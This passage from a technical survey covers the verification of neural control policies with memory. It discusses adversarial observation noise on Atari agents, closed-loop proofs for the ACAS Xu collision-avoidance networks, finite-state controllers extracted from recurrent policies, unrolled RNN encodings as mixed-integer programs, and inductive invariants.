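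They also compared two agents for Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where one observation describes the complete state. An ordinary agent with a window of five observations was much more vulnerable to attack than one with a single observation. They suggest that the larger number of inputs, 20 instead of 4, made the network more complex and easier to attack. Each distorted observation also stays in the longer window for five decisions, which may have contributed.

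### Searching every action that noise can cause

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an Atari state as one colour image and, like the state-adversarial model, gives each state its own perturbation δ_t. When an agent's input is a frame stack, the same image can therefore be distorted in up to four different ways.

One of their algorithms certifies single actions. At each decision, the agent averages the network's estimates over 10,000 noisy copies of the input. The gap between the averages for the best and second-best actions gives a radius within which changes to the input cannot change the choice. On Pong, the radius varied during the rally and was low after a serve towards the opponent. No action of the agent is critical at that point, so a missing certificate there may not matter.

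CROP-LoRE is the closest of these methods to a multi-step proof. It runs the game forward from one initial state. Wherever noise of a given size could change the agent's action, it tries every action the noise could cause and continues the game from each. The lowest score among the resulting games is a lower bound on the agent's score under attack. The emulator supplies the images that follow each action, so the search doesn't need a formula for the screen or linked copies of the network.

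With persistent noise, the lower bound is still valid if the limit covers the whole stack, but it may be lower than necessary. In the one-pixel game, the search would follow the branch with two false moves in a row, even though sensor noise cannot produce that sequence.

Wu and colleagues ran the search for 200 steps. On Pong, it gave a bound above zero only when both the added noise and the attack were small, while the results for Freeway were much stronger. The search's running time can grow exponentially with the length of the game, and the bound applies only to the initial state the search started from.

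The bound also holds only with some level of confidence, because each radius is estimated from random samples. If an attack could change the action in N states, Wu and colleagues put the overall confidence at (1 − α)^N, with α set to 0.05. This confidence drops below one half once N reaches 14. They expect N to be small in practice because attackers can usually disturb only a few steps, but a sensor with constant noise disturbs every step.

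## Memory with few values in ACAS Xu and in automata extracted from recurrent policies

Some policies have a memory with only a few possible values, so a verifier can list them and work out which can occur in which situation. The windows of Aurora, Pensieve and the Atari agents hold real numbers or thousands of pixels, and a verifier can describe their possible contents only with constraints.

### One advisory of memory

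ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), which requires no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers first stored the advisories in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and later explored neural networks as a replacement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described a version with 45 networks that needs less than 3 megabytes, and used it to test the Reluplex verifier, from which Marabou developed.

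Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The system selects the network using τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes nine values from 0 to 100 seconds, and the previous advisory, which takes five values.

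The policy's only memory is the previous advisory, and each new advisory replaces it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) notes that each network treats τ and the previous advisory as constants. A query on one network therefore fixes the memory through the choice of network and lets the five inputs take any values in the property's ranges, with no constraint linking the memory to the inputs. The query may include combinations that never occur in an encounter, such as a previous advisory of "strong left" with an intruder ten miles ahead, although each is possible on its own.

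### A violation that may be unreachable

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 2 requires that COC never get the worst score when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. They tested it on the 36 networks whose previous advisory is a turn and found violations in 35. They judged these acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

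This explains the outputs, but it doesn't show that the situation can arise. According to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), the system always commands COC beyond 60,760 feet, so the previous advisory is COC when an intruder comes into range. Property 2 applies to roughly the outermost 4,800 feet of the range, which the aircraft need nearly four seconds to cross even head-on at the highest speeds the property allows. A violation on the way in would require one of the nine COC networks to advise a turn there against an almost stationary intruder. Otherwise, a turn would have to begin at closer range and the system would have to keep advising turns until the distance exceeded 55,948 feet again. If neither can happen, all 35 violations are spurious.

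The query for property 2 cannot settle this because it doesn't include the COC networks, but another of the ten properties gives part of the answer. Katz and colleagues proved that the network with previous advisory COC and τ = 0 always advises COC if the intruder is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away, at least 40 degrees off the nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. When both aircraft stay at the same altitude, no turn can begin in that part of the region, so a violation of property 2 there would need a turn that began somewhere else.

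Because the memory has only five values, verifying from an unconstrained start takes five queries for each value of τ, one per network. Properties 3 and 4 require that the system never outputs COC when the intruder is directly ahead at 1,500 to 1,800 feet. Property 3 covers an intruder that is approaching, and Property 4 covers one that is moving away more slowly than the system's own aircraft. Katz and colleagues proved both properties on all 42 networks they tried. For τ up to 40 seconds, these 42 include the networks for all five previous advisories, so the proofs hold whatever the system advised before.

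These properties are still a standard test for verifiers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with one network, one decision and a time limit of 116 seconds. Solving all of them would not show that the system prevents collisions, because that depends on where a sequence of advisories takes the aircraft.

### Following the advisory forwards

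In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) included the previous advisory in the state and tracked it from one second to the next. They did this for two systems of their own, inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks and issues the same five advisories as ACAS Xu, while VerticalCAS has nine networks and issues nine advisories to climb, descend or hold.

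They divide the space of encounters into small cells. For each cell and network, the verifier Reluval determines which advisories the network could give somewhere in the cell. The analysis then assumes that any of these advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, and computes which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. The advisory that led to a cell selects the network for the next second. The analysis repeats these steps until the set of reachable cells includes a near collision or stops changing. For VerticalCAS, a near collision is a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the set stops changing first, the sets together form an inductive invariant, and the proof covers encounters of any length.

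For HorizontalCAS, the first set contains every position and heading at the largest countdown, τ = 80 seconds. At each later step, Julian and Kochenderfer add the cells at the edge of sensor range to cover intruders that appear later. They define these sets by geometry and countdown, without stating which previous advisories are included. If all five are allowed, the proof covers any earlier alert. If only COC is allowed, it covers encounters that begin without a recent alert, which is the usual case. In either case, the starting advisory is gone from the policy's memory after one second, but its effect on the aircraft's positions remains.

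HorizontalCAS passed with a minimum separation of 1,046 feet, after 14.8 billion Reluval queries that took 227 hours of processor time. The proof fixes the two speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and assumes that the aircraft turn at exactly the advised rate. When the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly, the analysis reached a near collision, which may be spurious because the cells are coarser than the real motion. The VerticalCAS proof was more tolerant and still held when accelerations deviated from their intended values by up to 5 feet per second squared.

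Delayed pilot responses increase the number of memory values. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled a three-second delay by letting the pilot of the VerticalCAS aircraft follow any of the last three advisories, so the analysis had to record sequences of three. With nine advisories, there are up to 9³ = 729 such sequences. With this delay, many near collisions became reachable. If the system advises descending below an intruder while the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb, the aircraft passes above the intruder and the system may reverse its advice repeatedly. A rule that blocks a second reversal solved the problem, but the analysis then also had to track the number of reversals so far.

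### Searching backwards from a collision

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists several more closed-loop studies of collision-avoidance networks. According to Bak and Tran, those of the 45 ACAS Xu networks covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran aimed to cover every speed and angle in the system's operating range.

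They changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before it runs a network. Each network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and the analysis only has to run it on them. The search begins at the collisions and goes back in time:

1. Divide all collision states into small pieces, and pair each piece with each of the five previous advisories.
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier if the system's own aircraft flew that advisory.
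3. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the corresponding network on every grid point in that earlier region. Keep only the points where its output is the advisory that the aircraft flew.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no points remain or one of them lies beyond 60,760 feet, where encounters begin.

With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the first step produces 1,267,200 pieces. Memory is unconstrained at the collision, so the list includes pairs of advisory and geometry that never occur together. The search removes these pairs because no network output leads to them, which leaves them without predecessors. If the search started from violations of property 2 instead of collisions, it could test whether any encounter reaches such a violation, at least in the rounded system.

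Bak and Tran define the starting advisory as COC, which is consistent with the system commanding COC out of range. Their printed algorithm does not check for COC, and reports an unsafe path as soon as it reaches a point beyond 60,760 feet, whichever of the five previous advisories it has assumed there. Its counterexamples may therefore be spurious, but Bak and Tran also replay each one on the original networks without rounding. If a replay starts with COC, as their definition requires, any collision in it is real within their model of the aircraft.

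They found such collisions in under a minute. In one, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder, and the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but too late to prevent the collision. This also shows that ACAS Xu can issue turns at long range, although the speeds are the reverse of those in property 2. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. The model assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and a pilot who obeys at once, so the failures can't be due to sensor noise or a slow pilot.

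Random simulation rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the vertical separation was shrinking.

Bak and Tran also obtained a proof for a narrower range, in which the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and required a finer grid. It applies to the rounded system, and they warn that the original could still be unsafe. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran write that a more conservative version of the method could cover the time between checks.

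### Giving a recurrent policy a finite memory

Engineers designed the previous advisory to have five values, but the hidden state of a recurrent network has no such fixed set of values. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) construct a finite set by replacing the network with a small automaton.

The automaton is a *finite-state controller*. It has a finite set of memory nodes, including an initial node, and two tables. For each node and observation, one table gives the probability of every action and the other gives the next node. To obtain the nodes, Carr and colleagues insert a quantized bottleneck into the trained network. This component compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, so there are at most 3^B codes (27 when B = 3). Hidden states with the same code become one memory node.

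They then simulate the modified network in its environment and record each code, action, observation and next code. The codes that occur become the nodes, and the recorded transitions fill the table of next nodes. The action probabilities come from the network's output layer.

The environment must be a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with finitely many states and known probabilities for every move. Combined with the controller, it becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves at random with fixed probabilities and leaves no choices open. Each state of the chain is a pair (s, n) of an environment state and a memory node, and

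P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = Σ α(a | n, z) · P(s′ | s, a),

where z is the observation in s, α(a | n, z) is the probability that the controller chooses action a, and the sum includes only the actions after which the controller moves to node n′. This is the pair (e, m) of environment and memory again, but now there are finitely many pairs. A model checker called PRISM solves a system of linear equations to find the exact probability of reaching a goal, or the expected cost of getting there, over runs of any length. Every run begins at the initial node, which is a reset start.

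### Counterexamples as training data

If the controller misses its target, Carr and colleagues use the result of the check to decide what to improve. In their example, three states look the same to the agent, which must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory node that always moves up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. The model checker identifies the critical pairs, which here are the single node paired with each of two of the states.

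The method then uses entropy to measure how random the controller's actions are in the critical pairs, with 0 for a fixed action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. High entropy suggests that the network's choices are close to arbitrary because it rarely met these situations in training, so it needs more data. Low entropy suggests that the network consistently favors certain actions but the controller has too few nodes to reproduce this behavior, so the method raises B and extracts a new controller. One sentence in the paper's outline reverses these two responses, but the formal rule and the example both follow the version given here. In the example, the entropy is 0, so the method adds a second node, and the new controller alternates between up and down and meets the target.

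To generate new training data, Carr and colleagues start from the critical states and run a policy that sees the full state and meets the target. The recurrent network learns to copy this policy's actions from observations alone. In a real run, the network's hidden state at a critical state would depend on the earlier steps. Carr and colleagues don't say what hidden state the network starts with in these training sequences.

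### Small controllers for large environments

Carr and colleagues tested the method on three families of grid worlds, with ten rounds of retraining each. The aim in Maze and Grid is to reach a goal at low expected cost, and the aim in Navigation is a high probability of reaching a target area without hitting an obstacle. They compared the results with two established POMDP solvers and with their own earlier method from *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), in which people designed the controller's memory by hand for each problem.

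| Problem | Environment states | Extracted memory nodes | Extracted controller | Hand-designed memory | Best solver result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 11 | 2 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
| Maze(5) | 23 | 3 | 13.29 | 14.40 | 12.04 |
| Maze(10) | 38 | 5 | 23.02 | 100.21 | none |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 9 | 5.91 | 6.62 | 5.42 |
| Grid(25) | 625 | 16 | 35.32 | 531.05 | none |
| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.96 | none |

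The extracted controllers remain small as the environments grow. In Navigation(20), the controller has nine nodes and the environment has 160,000 states, so there are at most 1.44 million node-state pairs, and the whole procedure took about 2 hours and 16 minutes. On the tiny problems, the solvers are faster and their results are slightly better. Carr and colleagues report values within 2% of the optimum. This is true of Maze(1), but the extracted controllers for Maze(5) and Grid(5) have costs 10% and 9% higher than the best solver result.

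### From the controller back to the network

The proof covers the extracted controller. It extends to the recurrent network only if the two act alike, and rounding the hidden state can make them act differently after many identical steps.

Suppose a policy should hold a brake while an alarm sounds. Its hidden state is one number, which starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 at every step with the alarm on. The network holds the brake while this number is below 0.95, so it lets go at the tenth step. If the bottleneck rounds the number to −1, 0 or 1 after each step, 0.1 becomes 0 again, and the extracted controller stays in the same node and keeps braking. A model checker would correctly prove that this controller never releases the brake, although the network does. If no simulated alarm lasted ten steps, the recorded runs would not show the difference.

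This gap doesn't matter if the controller is deployed in place of the network, and Carr and colleagues present the controller as their method's output. Deploying the network itself requires a separate argument, and one is available for runs of limited length. One can run the controller, feed the same history to the network, and measure at each step the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. If this difference averages d, the probability of any outcome within T steps differs between the two by at most T × d. With d = 0.001 and T = 100, a verified success rate of 0.98 for the controller would guarantee at least 0.88 for the network. In practice d would be estimated from simulations, so the guarantee would be statistical. Carr and colleagues don't report how closely the controller and network agree. A survey by Marzari and colleagues rates a 2021 version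 of the approach as only partly ready for use on trained policies.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report numbers for both sides of the gap. They train the recurrent network by reinforcement learning, without a policy that sees the full state, and they let the user choose any number of memory nodes, not only powers of three. They also compute the controller's tables for every combination of node and observation, so no entry depends on whether a simulation visited it. They could not get the method of Carr and colleagues to run, so they do not compare against it directly.

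Each network's performance was estimated from 512 simulated runs, while the controller's was computed exactly. On a drone problem with 520,000 states, the networks reached the goal in 61% of runs, compared with a verified 58% for three-node controllers. On two other problems, the figures were 85% for the networks and 84% for the controllers, and 100% and 99%. Similar averages don't prove that the network and controller choose the same actions, since two policies can succeed equally often in different runs.

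The performance gap between the extracted controller and the network was wider when one controller had to work in a whole family of environments. In one such problem, the gap grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the rounding from the component that extracts the controller, the component performed as well as the network, so the loss came from restricting the memory to a few nodes. For that problem, a small controller that a model checker can handle exactly is a poor substitute for the network.

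## Recurrent agents unrolled from a fixed hidden state

Carr and colleagues made recurrent memory finite by replacing the network with a small controller. A verifier can also analyze the original network if the number of steps is limited and the initial hidden state is known. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) developed a method that assumes the hidden state starts at zero. They knew of no earlier way to verify agents controlled by recurrent networks.

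### From a loop to a row of layers

Their agent has one recurrent layer. At step t it computes

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t), with h₀ = 0,

where x_t is the newest observation, and an output layer turns the latest h into an action. The loop only means that the network uses the same weights again at each step. For a fixed number of steps, one can write the repetitions out as separate layers. With three observations, they are

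h₁ = ReLU(W_x x₁), h₂ = ReLU(W_h h₁ + W_x x₂), h₃ = ReLU(W_h h₂ + W_x x₃).

Unrolling a recurrent network for three steps from a fixed hidden state produces an ordinary feedforward network that takes all three observations as input. Existing verifiers can handle this network, and it gives the same output as the recurrent network for every sequence of three observations.

Because the initial hidden state h₀ is zero, the term W_h h₀ vanishes, and the first layer of the unrolled network has no input for earlier memory. To allow a different initial state, one would add the entries of h₀ to the network's inputs and bound their ranges.

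In a feedforward network of this kind, each layer receives values only from the layer before it. The third observation therefore has to travel through the earlier layers until the network needs it. Akintunde and colleagues give two ways to do this:

- *Input on Start* multiplies every observation by W_x in the first layer and carries the products forward.
- *Input on Demand* carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one by W_x only at its own step.

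Raw observations are usually much smaller than the products. For eight observations of two numbers each and 16 hidden units, the first layer has 8 × 16 = 128 nodes under Input on Start and 16 + 7 × 2 = 30 under Input on Demand. Over all eight layers, the totals are 576 and 184, and 128 of the nodes in each network compute hidden states.

The nodes that carry values must copy them unchanged. The paper's definitions apply ReLU at every hidden node, which would turn a carried value of −0.3 into 0, so the equivalence needs an exception for these nodes.

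### One ReLU as four inequalities

The verifier then translates the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. The encoding comes from Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, who studied agents without memory. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU unit, y its output, and δ a variable that is either 0 or 1. The constraints are

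y ≥ z, y ≤ z + Mδ, y ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − δ),

where M is a constant larger than z can ever be in size. If δ is 0, the first two constraints force y = z, and the unit is on. If δ is 1, the last two force y = 0, and the unit is off. The solver can't choose the wrong phase. With z = 2, for example, δ = 1 would require y to be at least 2 and at most 0.

The choice of M affects correctness and speed. If z is 2 and M is 1, neither value of δ works, so the query excludes a real run and may return UNSAT when a violation exists. A very large M is safe but slows the solver, which begins by letting δ take fractional values, and a large M then permits outputs far from either phase. Recurrence makes M harder to choose because hidden values can grow from step to step. A unit that adds up to 1 to its own previous value can reach 8 after eight steps, so an M of 2 that is enough for the first step would be too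 small by the eighth.

### Eight steps of a pendulum

Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool, RNSVerify, on a simulated pendulum that an agent must keep upright. They trained a recurrent network with 16 hidden units to push with a force of −1 or 1 at each step. The network observes the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity v, which together are the whole state, so a policy without memory could also keep the pendulum upright.

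The simulation advances by a twentieth of a second per step. With the constants from the 2018 paper, its equations are

v′ = v + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15a, θ′ = θ + 0.05v′,

where a is the force. A small ReLU network replaces the sine, because the solver accepts only piecewise linear functions. Every run begins with a hidden state of zeros, an angle from 0 to π/64 and a velocity from 0 to 0.3, so the pendulum is upright or leaning slightly right. The property is that after n steps it leans no more than ε to the left. The researchers checked n from 1 to 8 and four values of ε, on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory.

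| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand | Longest time, Input on Start | Longest time, Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 7.2 s | 5.4 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 74 s | 14 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693 s | 0.7 s |

Both counts grow as the cube of n, mainly because the procedure builds a new unrolled network for every decision, with the hidden state reset to zeros. Eight decisions need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer, although eight would be enough if each decision passed its hidden state to the next. The carried inputs account for the rest of the growth. In the measurements by Akintunde and colleagues, Input on Demand was faster in every case from n = 4, but Input on Start was slightly faster in five of the eight cases at two and three steps. They nevertheless write that Input on Demand was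 faster in all cases.

In one counterexample, the pendulum starts at θ = 0 and v = 0, the network pushes left three times, and the pendulum ends at θ = −0.046, beyond the limit of π/70 ≈ 0.045. Three left pushes in the exact equations give the same angle, so approximating the sine did not cause this violation.

The equations also show that 16 of the 32 checks hold for any policy. Of all the starts in the set and all sequences of pushes, starting upright and pushing left at every step moves the angle furthest left. The angle is then −0.046 after three steps, −0.079 after four, −0.123 after five and −0.334 after eight. Any policy therefore satisfies the property for the first two steps when ε = π/70, the first three when ε = π/50, the first four when ε = π/30 and the first seven when ε = π/10.

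Under Input on Demand, the running time drops as soon as a violation becomes possible. For ε = π/10, it falls from 32 seconds at seven steps to 0.7 seconds at eight. This is probably because the solver finds the run of left pushes as soon as such a run counts as a violation. If so, the network fails every check that a policy could fail, just like a controller that always pushes left. The experiment is therefore a poor test of a policy that depends on its memory, though it does show that the tool can find a fault within 0.4 seconds of simulated motion.

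### Passing the hidden state on

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) calculates that unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1) × n nodes, and concludes that unrolling suits only small networks and short runs. RNSVerify's encoding grows faster than this because it uses a separate unrolled network for each decision.

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removes the repetition by defining the possible hidden states at step t through those at step t − 1, so each step adds one set of constraints. The encoding also handles several recurrent layers. The paper gives no running times, but *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) reports running times for its own implementation of this encoding, for RNSVerify and for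 a newer method.

The newer method begins by calculating a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one step after another. These limits sometimes settle the query on their own. Otherwise, they show that some ReLU units can have only one phase, which removes variables from the mixed-integer program. The test was a lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the property limited its tilt after t steps. For a limit of π/30, the times in seconds were:

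| Steps | RNSVerify | Hosseini and Lomuscio's encoding | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336 | 193 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain over the 2023 encoding as around an order of magnitude at larger numbers of steps, but they measured roughly a factor of four at ten steps. The gain over RNSVerify is about a factor of 170 at five steps. Ten steps is still a short run, and the paper uses inductive invariants for properties that must hold without a time limit.

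### A starting state that never fades

These checks can start from a hidden state of zeros because they begin at the start of an episode. To check a later decision, one might start from an arbitrary hidden state and add warm-up steps. Warm-up steps replace the arbitrary values in an observation window, but they may never remove the effect of an arbitrary initial hidden state.

A small network that Hosseini and colleagues use to explain their method shows the problem. Its two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its only memory is the number

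z_t = ReLU(z_{t−1} + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)).

The update never adds more to z than it subtracts, so z cannot rise. If z starts at 0, it stays there, and the property z ≤ 2 always holds. If a query instead lets z start anywhere from 0 to 5, the verifier can choose z = 5 and the inputs (0, 1). Both inner terms then equal 1, so z is 5 at every later step. This violation is spurious, and no number of warm-up steps removes it.

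### When the start does fade

Some networks do lose the influence of their starting state. Take two hidden states, h and g, and feed both the same observations. Suppose that one update always shrinks the distance between them by a factor c or more, with c below 1:

‖f(h, o) − f(g, o)‖ ≤ c ‖h − g‖ for every h, g and o.

After one step the distance is at most c times what it was, after two steps c² times, and after t steps

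‖h_t − g_t‖ ≤ cᵗ ‖h₀ − g₀‖.

With c = 0.8 and an initial distance of 2, the difference after 20 steps is at most 2 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.023. This bound falls below 0.001 after 35 steps, or after 757 steps if c = 0.99.

For a layer of the form ReLU(W_h h + W_x x + b), c can be the largest factor by which W_h stretches any vector, because ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. If c < 1 and one update from the zero hidden state gives a vector of length at most B for every allowed input, then no run starting from zero produces a hidden state longer than B/(1 − c). For B = 0.4 and c = 0.8, this limit is 2.

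Warm-up can be made valid for networks that contract, meaning that when two copies receive the same observation, the distance between their hidden states shrinks to at most c < 1 times its previous value. The query starts at h = 0, runs t modelled steps, and then adds to each entry of the hidden state an unknown error of magnitude at most cᵗD, where D is the largest distance from zero that the hidden state reaches in real runs. This error is large enough because the real hidden state t steps before the decision is within D of zero, so after the same t observations the real and modelled hidden states are within cᵗD of each other. An UNSAT answer therefore holds for every decision at least t steps into an episode, and an ordinary check from reset covers the earlier ones.

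The warm-up actions have to be free variables in this query. If a copy of the network chose them starting from a zero hidden state, it might choose differently from the real network, and the query would then exclude the observations the real network receives.

### Why a trained policy may not satisfy the condition

There is no general reason for training to produce a c below 1, and tasks that need memory make it less likely. For example, an agent might see an arrow at the entrance to a long corridor and have to turn that way at the far end. Two runs that differ only in the arrow have the same observations in the corridor, but their hidden states must still be distinguishable at the junction. With c = 0.8 and an initial distance of 2, the difference after 100 steps would be at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small for the network to solve the task reliably.

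Designers often want a network's memory to fade slowly, because fast fading makes it hard to train on long tasks. Akintunde and colleagues initialised their pendulum network with a 2015 method by Le, Jaitly and Hinton that sets W_h to the identity matrix. This makes c exactly 1 at initialisation, so any change to the initial hidden state can persist until ReLU removes it. Training then changes the weights, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

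Even a small c gives no guarantee about the closed loop, because the derivation assumes identical observations. A tiny difference in hidden state can change the chosen action. The environment then evolves differently, and the network receives different observations from that step on.

Suppose two copies of a pendulum policy have almost equal hidden states, but one pushes left and the other right, and all later pushes are the same. The pendulums' velocities differ by 0.3 after that step. Near upright, gravity then multiplies the difference by about 1.21 per step in the long run, and after ten steps the two angles are about 0.26 radians (15 degrees) apart. A memory with c = 0.8 does not prevent this. A good policy would push both pendulums back towards the vertical, so the runs might converge again, but proving that requires analysing the policy and the environment together.

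If the hidden states differ by so little that no output changes by more than d, the agent chooses the same action as long as the output for its best action exceeds the next highest by more than 2d. No fixed positive difference is small enough to guarantee the same choice in every case, because this lead can be arbitrarily small near a tie.

### Burn-in during training

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) introduced R2D2, a recurrent agent that quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games. R2D2 learns from recorded 80-step stretches of play, most of which begin in the middle of an episode, so training, like verification, requires a hidden state for the first step of each stretch.

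Setting the initial hidden state to zeros is the simplest choice, but the agent rarely had that hidden state at that point in play. The program can instead save the hidden state from play, but it is outdated by the time of training because the network's weights have changed. Either choice can be combined with *burn-in*, in which the network first runs through some recorded steps (40 in these experiments) without learning from them, so that its hidden state can recover.

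Kapturowski and colleagues measured how far the network's estimates of future reward shifted, relative to the largest estimate, when training rebuilt the hidden state instead of using the recorded one. On several three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, starting from zeros caused much larger shifts than starting from the saved state. The shifts were smaller at the end of a stretch than at the beginning, but starting from zeros was still clearly worse. Burn-in from zeros removed part of the error at the beginning but made little difference at the end, where combining burn-in with the saved state gave the smallest errors.

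This experiment satisfies the assumption of the derivation above, because the recorded observations are the same whatever the hidden state. If these networks had multiplied differences in hidden state by 0.8 at each step, 40 steps of burn-in would have left about 0.01% of the initial difference. The persistent error suggests that differences faded much more slowly. But the comparison isn't exact, because the recorded states were slightly outdated, which caused some of the measured shift.

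Training also affects how much the network depends on old memory. When Kapturowski and colleagues limited trained agents to a short stretch of history, agents trained from saved hidden states lost performance faster than agents trained from a hidden state of zeros. They conclude that training from zeros discourages a network from using its memory. Such a network may be easier to verify with a short warm-up but do worse on tasks that need a long memory.

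Verifying 40 steps of burn-in also takes a lot of computation. The fastest times above are for ten steps of a network with 64 recurrent units. A burn-in that works well on average can't support a proof without a bound on the remaining error, such as cᵗD.

### A zero start in the middle of an episode

Unrolling from reset with a model of the environment largely avoids the impossible hidden states that Marzari and Marchesini object to, because every hidden state in the query comes from a modelled run. The problem returns when the environment starts in a state where no episode begins.

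The pendulum results cover only episodes that begin near upright with an empty memory. The task also includes swinging the pendulum up, so in many episodes the agent reaches the same angles and velocities later, with a hidden state shaped by the swing. The network may push differently then, and the checks do not cover those cases.

A query that starts mid-episode with a hidden state of zeros can report false violations and miss real ones. If it starts the corridor agent at the junction, the network has never seen an arrow, so a wrong turn is a spurious violation. If the network turns left by default, a check that it turns left returns UNSAT, even though in a real run it might store a left arrow badly and turn right.

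Hosseini and colleagues allow a set of starting hidden states instead of one, which could fix this. But their definition pairs every starting state of the environment with every hidden state in the set. A set with several members would therefore pair a hidden state from the left-arrow corridor with a right arrow on the wall. Ruling out such pairs requires constraints that link the hidden state to the environment's starting state.

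Starting both the environment and the memory at reset avoids these mismatches, but an n-step check still misses slower failures. Let a policy keep a running average of a sensor reading between 0 and 1,

h′ = 0.8h + 0.2o,

and let it wrongly release a brake when h exceeds 0.9. From zero, eight readings of 1 bring h to 0.83, so an eight-step check is UNSAT. The eleventh reading brings it to 0.91, and the brake releases. The start fades quickly in this network, with c = 0.8, but a short check from zero still excludes the high averages that a long run produces.

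The error term in the warm-up query reveals the failure. Here D is 1, so after eight steps the error is at most 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17. Adding this to 0.83 allows averages up to 1, so the query is SAT. That result alone doesn't prove that the fault is real, because the error term may include hidden states that no run reaches. It does show that the verifier should search further from reset, where three more steps find the fault.

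## Invariants that bound recurrent memory over unlimited runs

Unrolling from reset covers only a fixed number of steps. To cover runs of any length, a verifier can look for an inductive invariant, a set of memory contents that includes every starting value. Any step that starts in the set must also end in it, whichever permitted observation arrives. If the set contains no bad state, the policy is safe at every step.

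### An interval that no run leaves

Take a policy whose hidden state is a single number with the update

h' = 0.5h + o,

where o lies between 0 and 1 and h starts at 0. Suppose the policy fails when h exceeds 1.9. The highest values come from observing 1 at every step, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. A check of four steps from zero finds nothing, and a check of five finds a real failure.

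If the policy fails only when h exceeds 2.1, it is safe, because from reset h approaches 2 without reaching it. Checking a fixed number of steps from reset cannot prove this for unlimited runs. Starting from any h between 0 and 10 doesn't help either, because that range includes h = 10, which leads to 6, 4 and 3 and stays above 2 at every later step.

The interval from 0 to 2 gives the proof. It contains the starting value, and if h is at most 2, the next value is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Checking this takes one copy of the update. No smaller closed interval works, because real runs get arbitrarily close to 2.

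The range from 0 to 10 is also an inductive invariant, since 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6, which is within the range, but it is too loose to prove a limit of 2.1. An interval from 0 to u is an invariant whenever u is at least 2, and it proves that limit only if u is at most 2.1. No invariant can prove a limit of 1.9, because every invariant must contain the reachable value 1.9375.

### Replacing memory with a bound

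In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz automate the search for such bounds. Their running example has one neuron,

v = ReLU(m + x),

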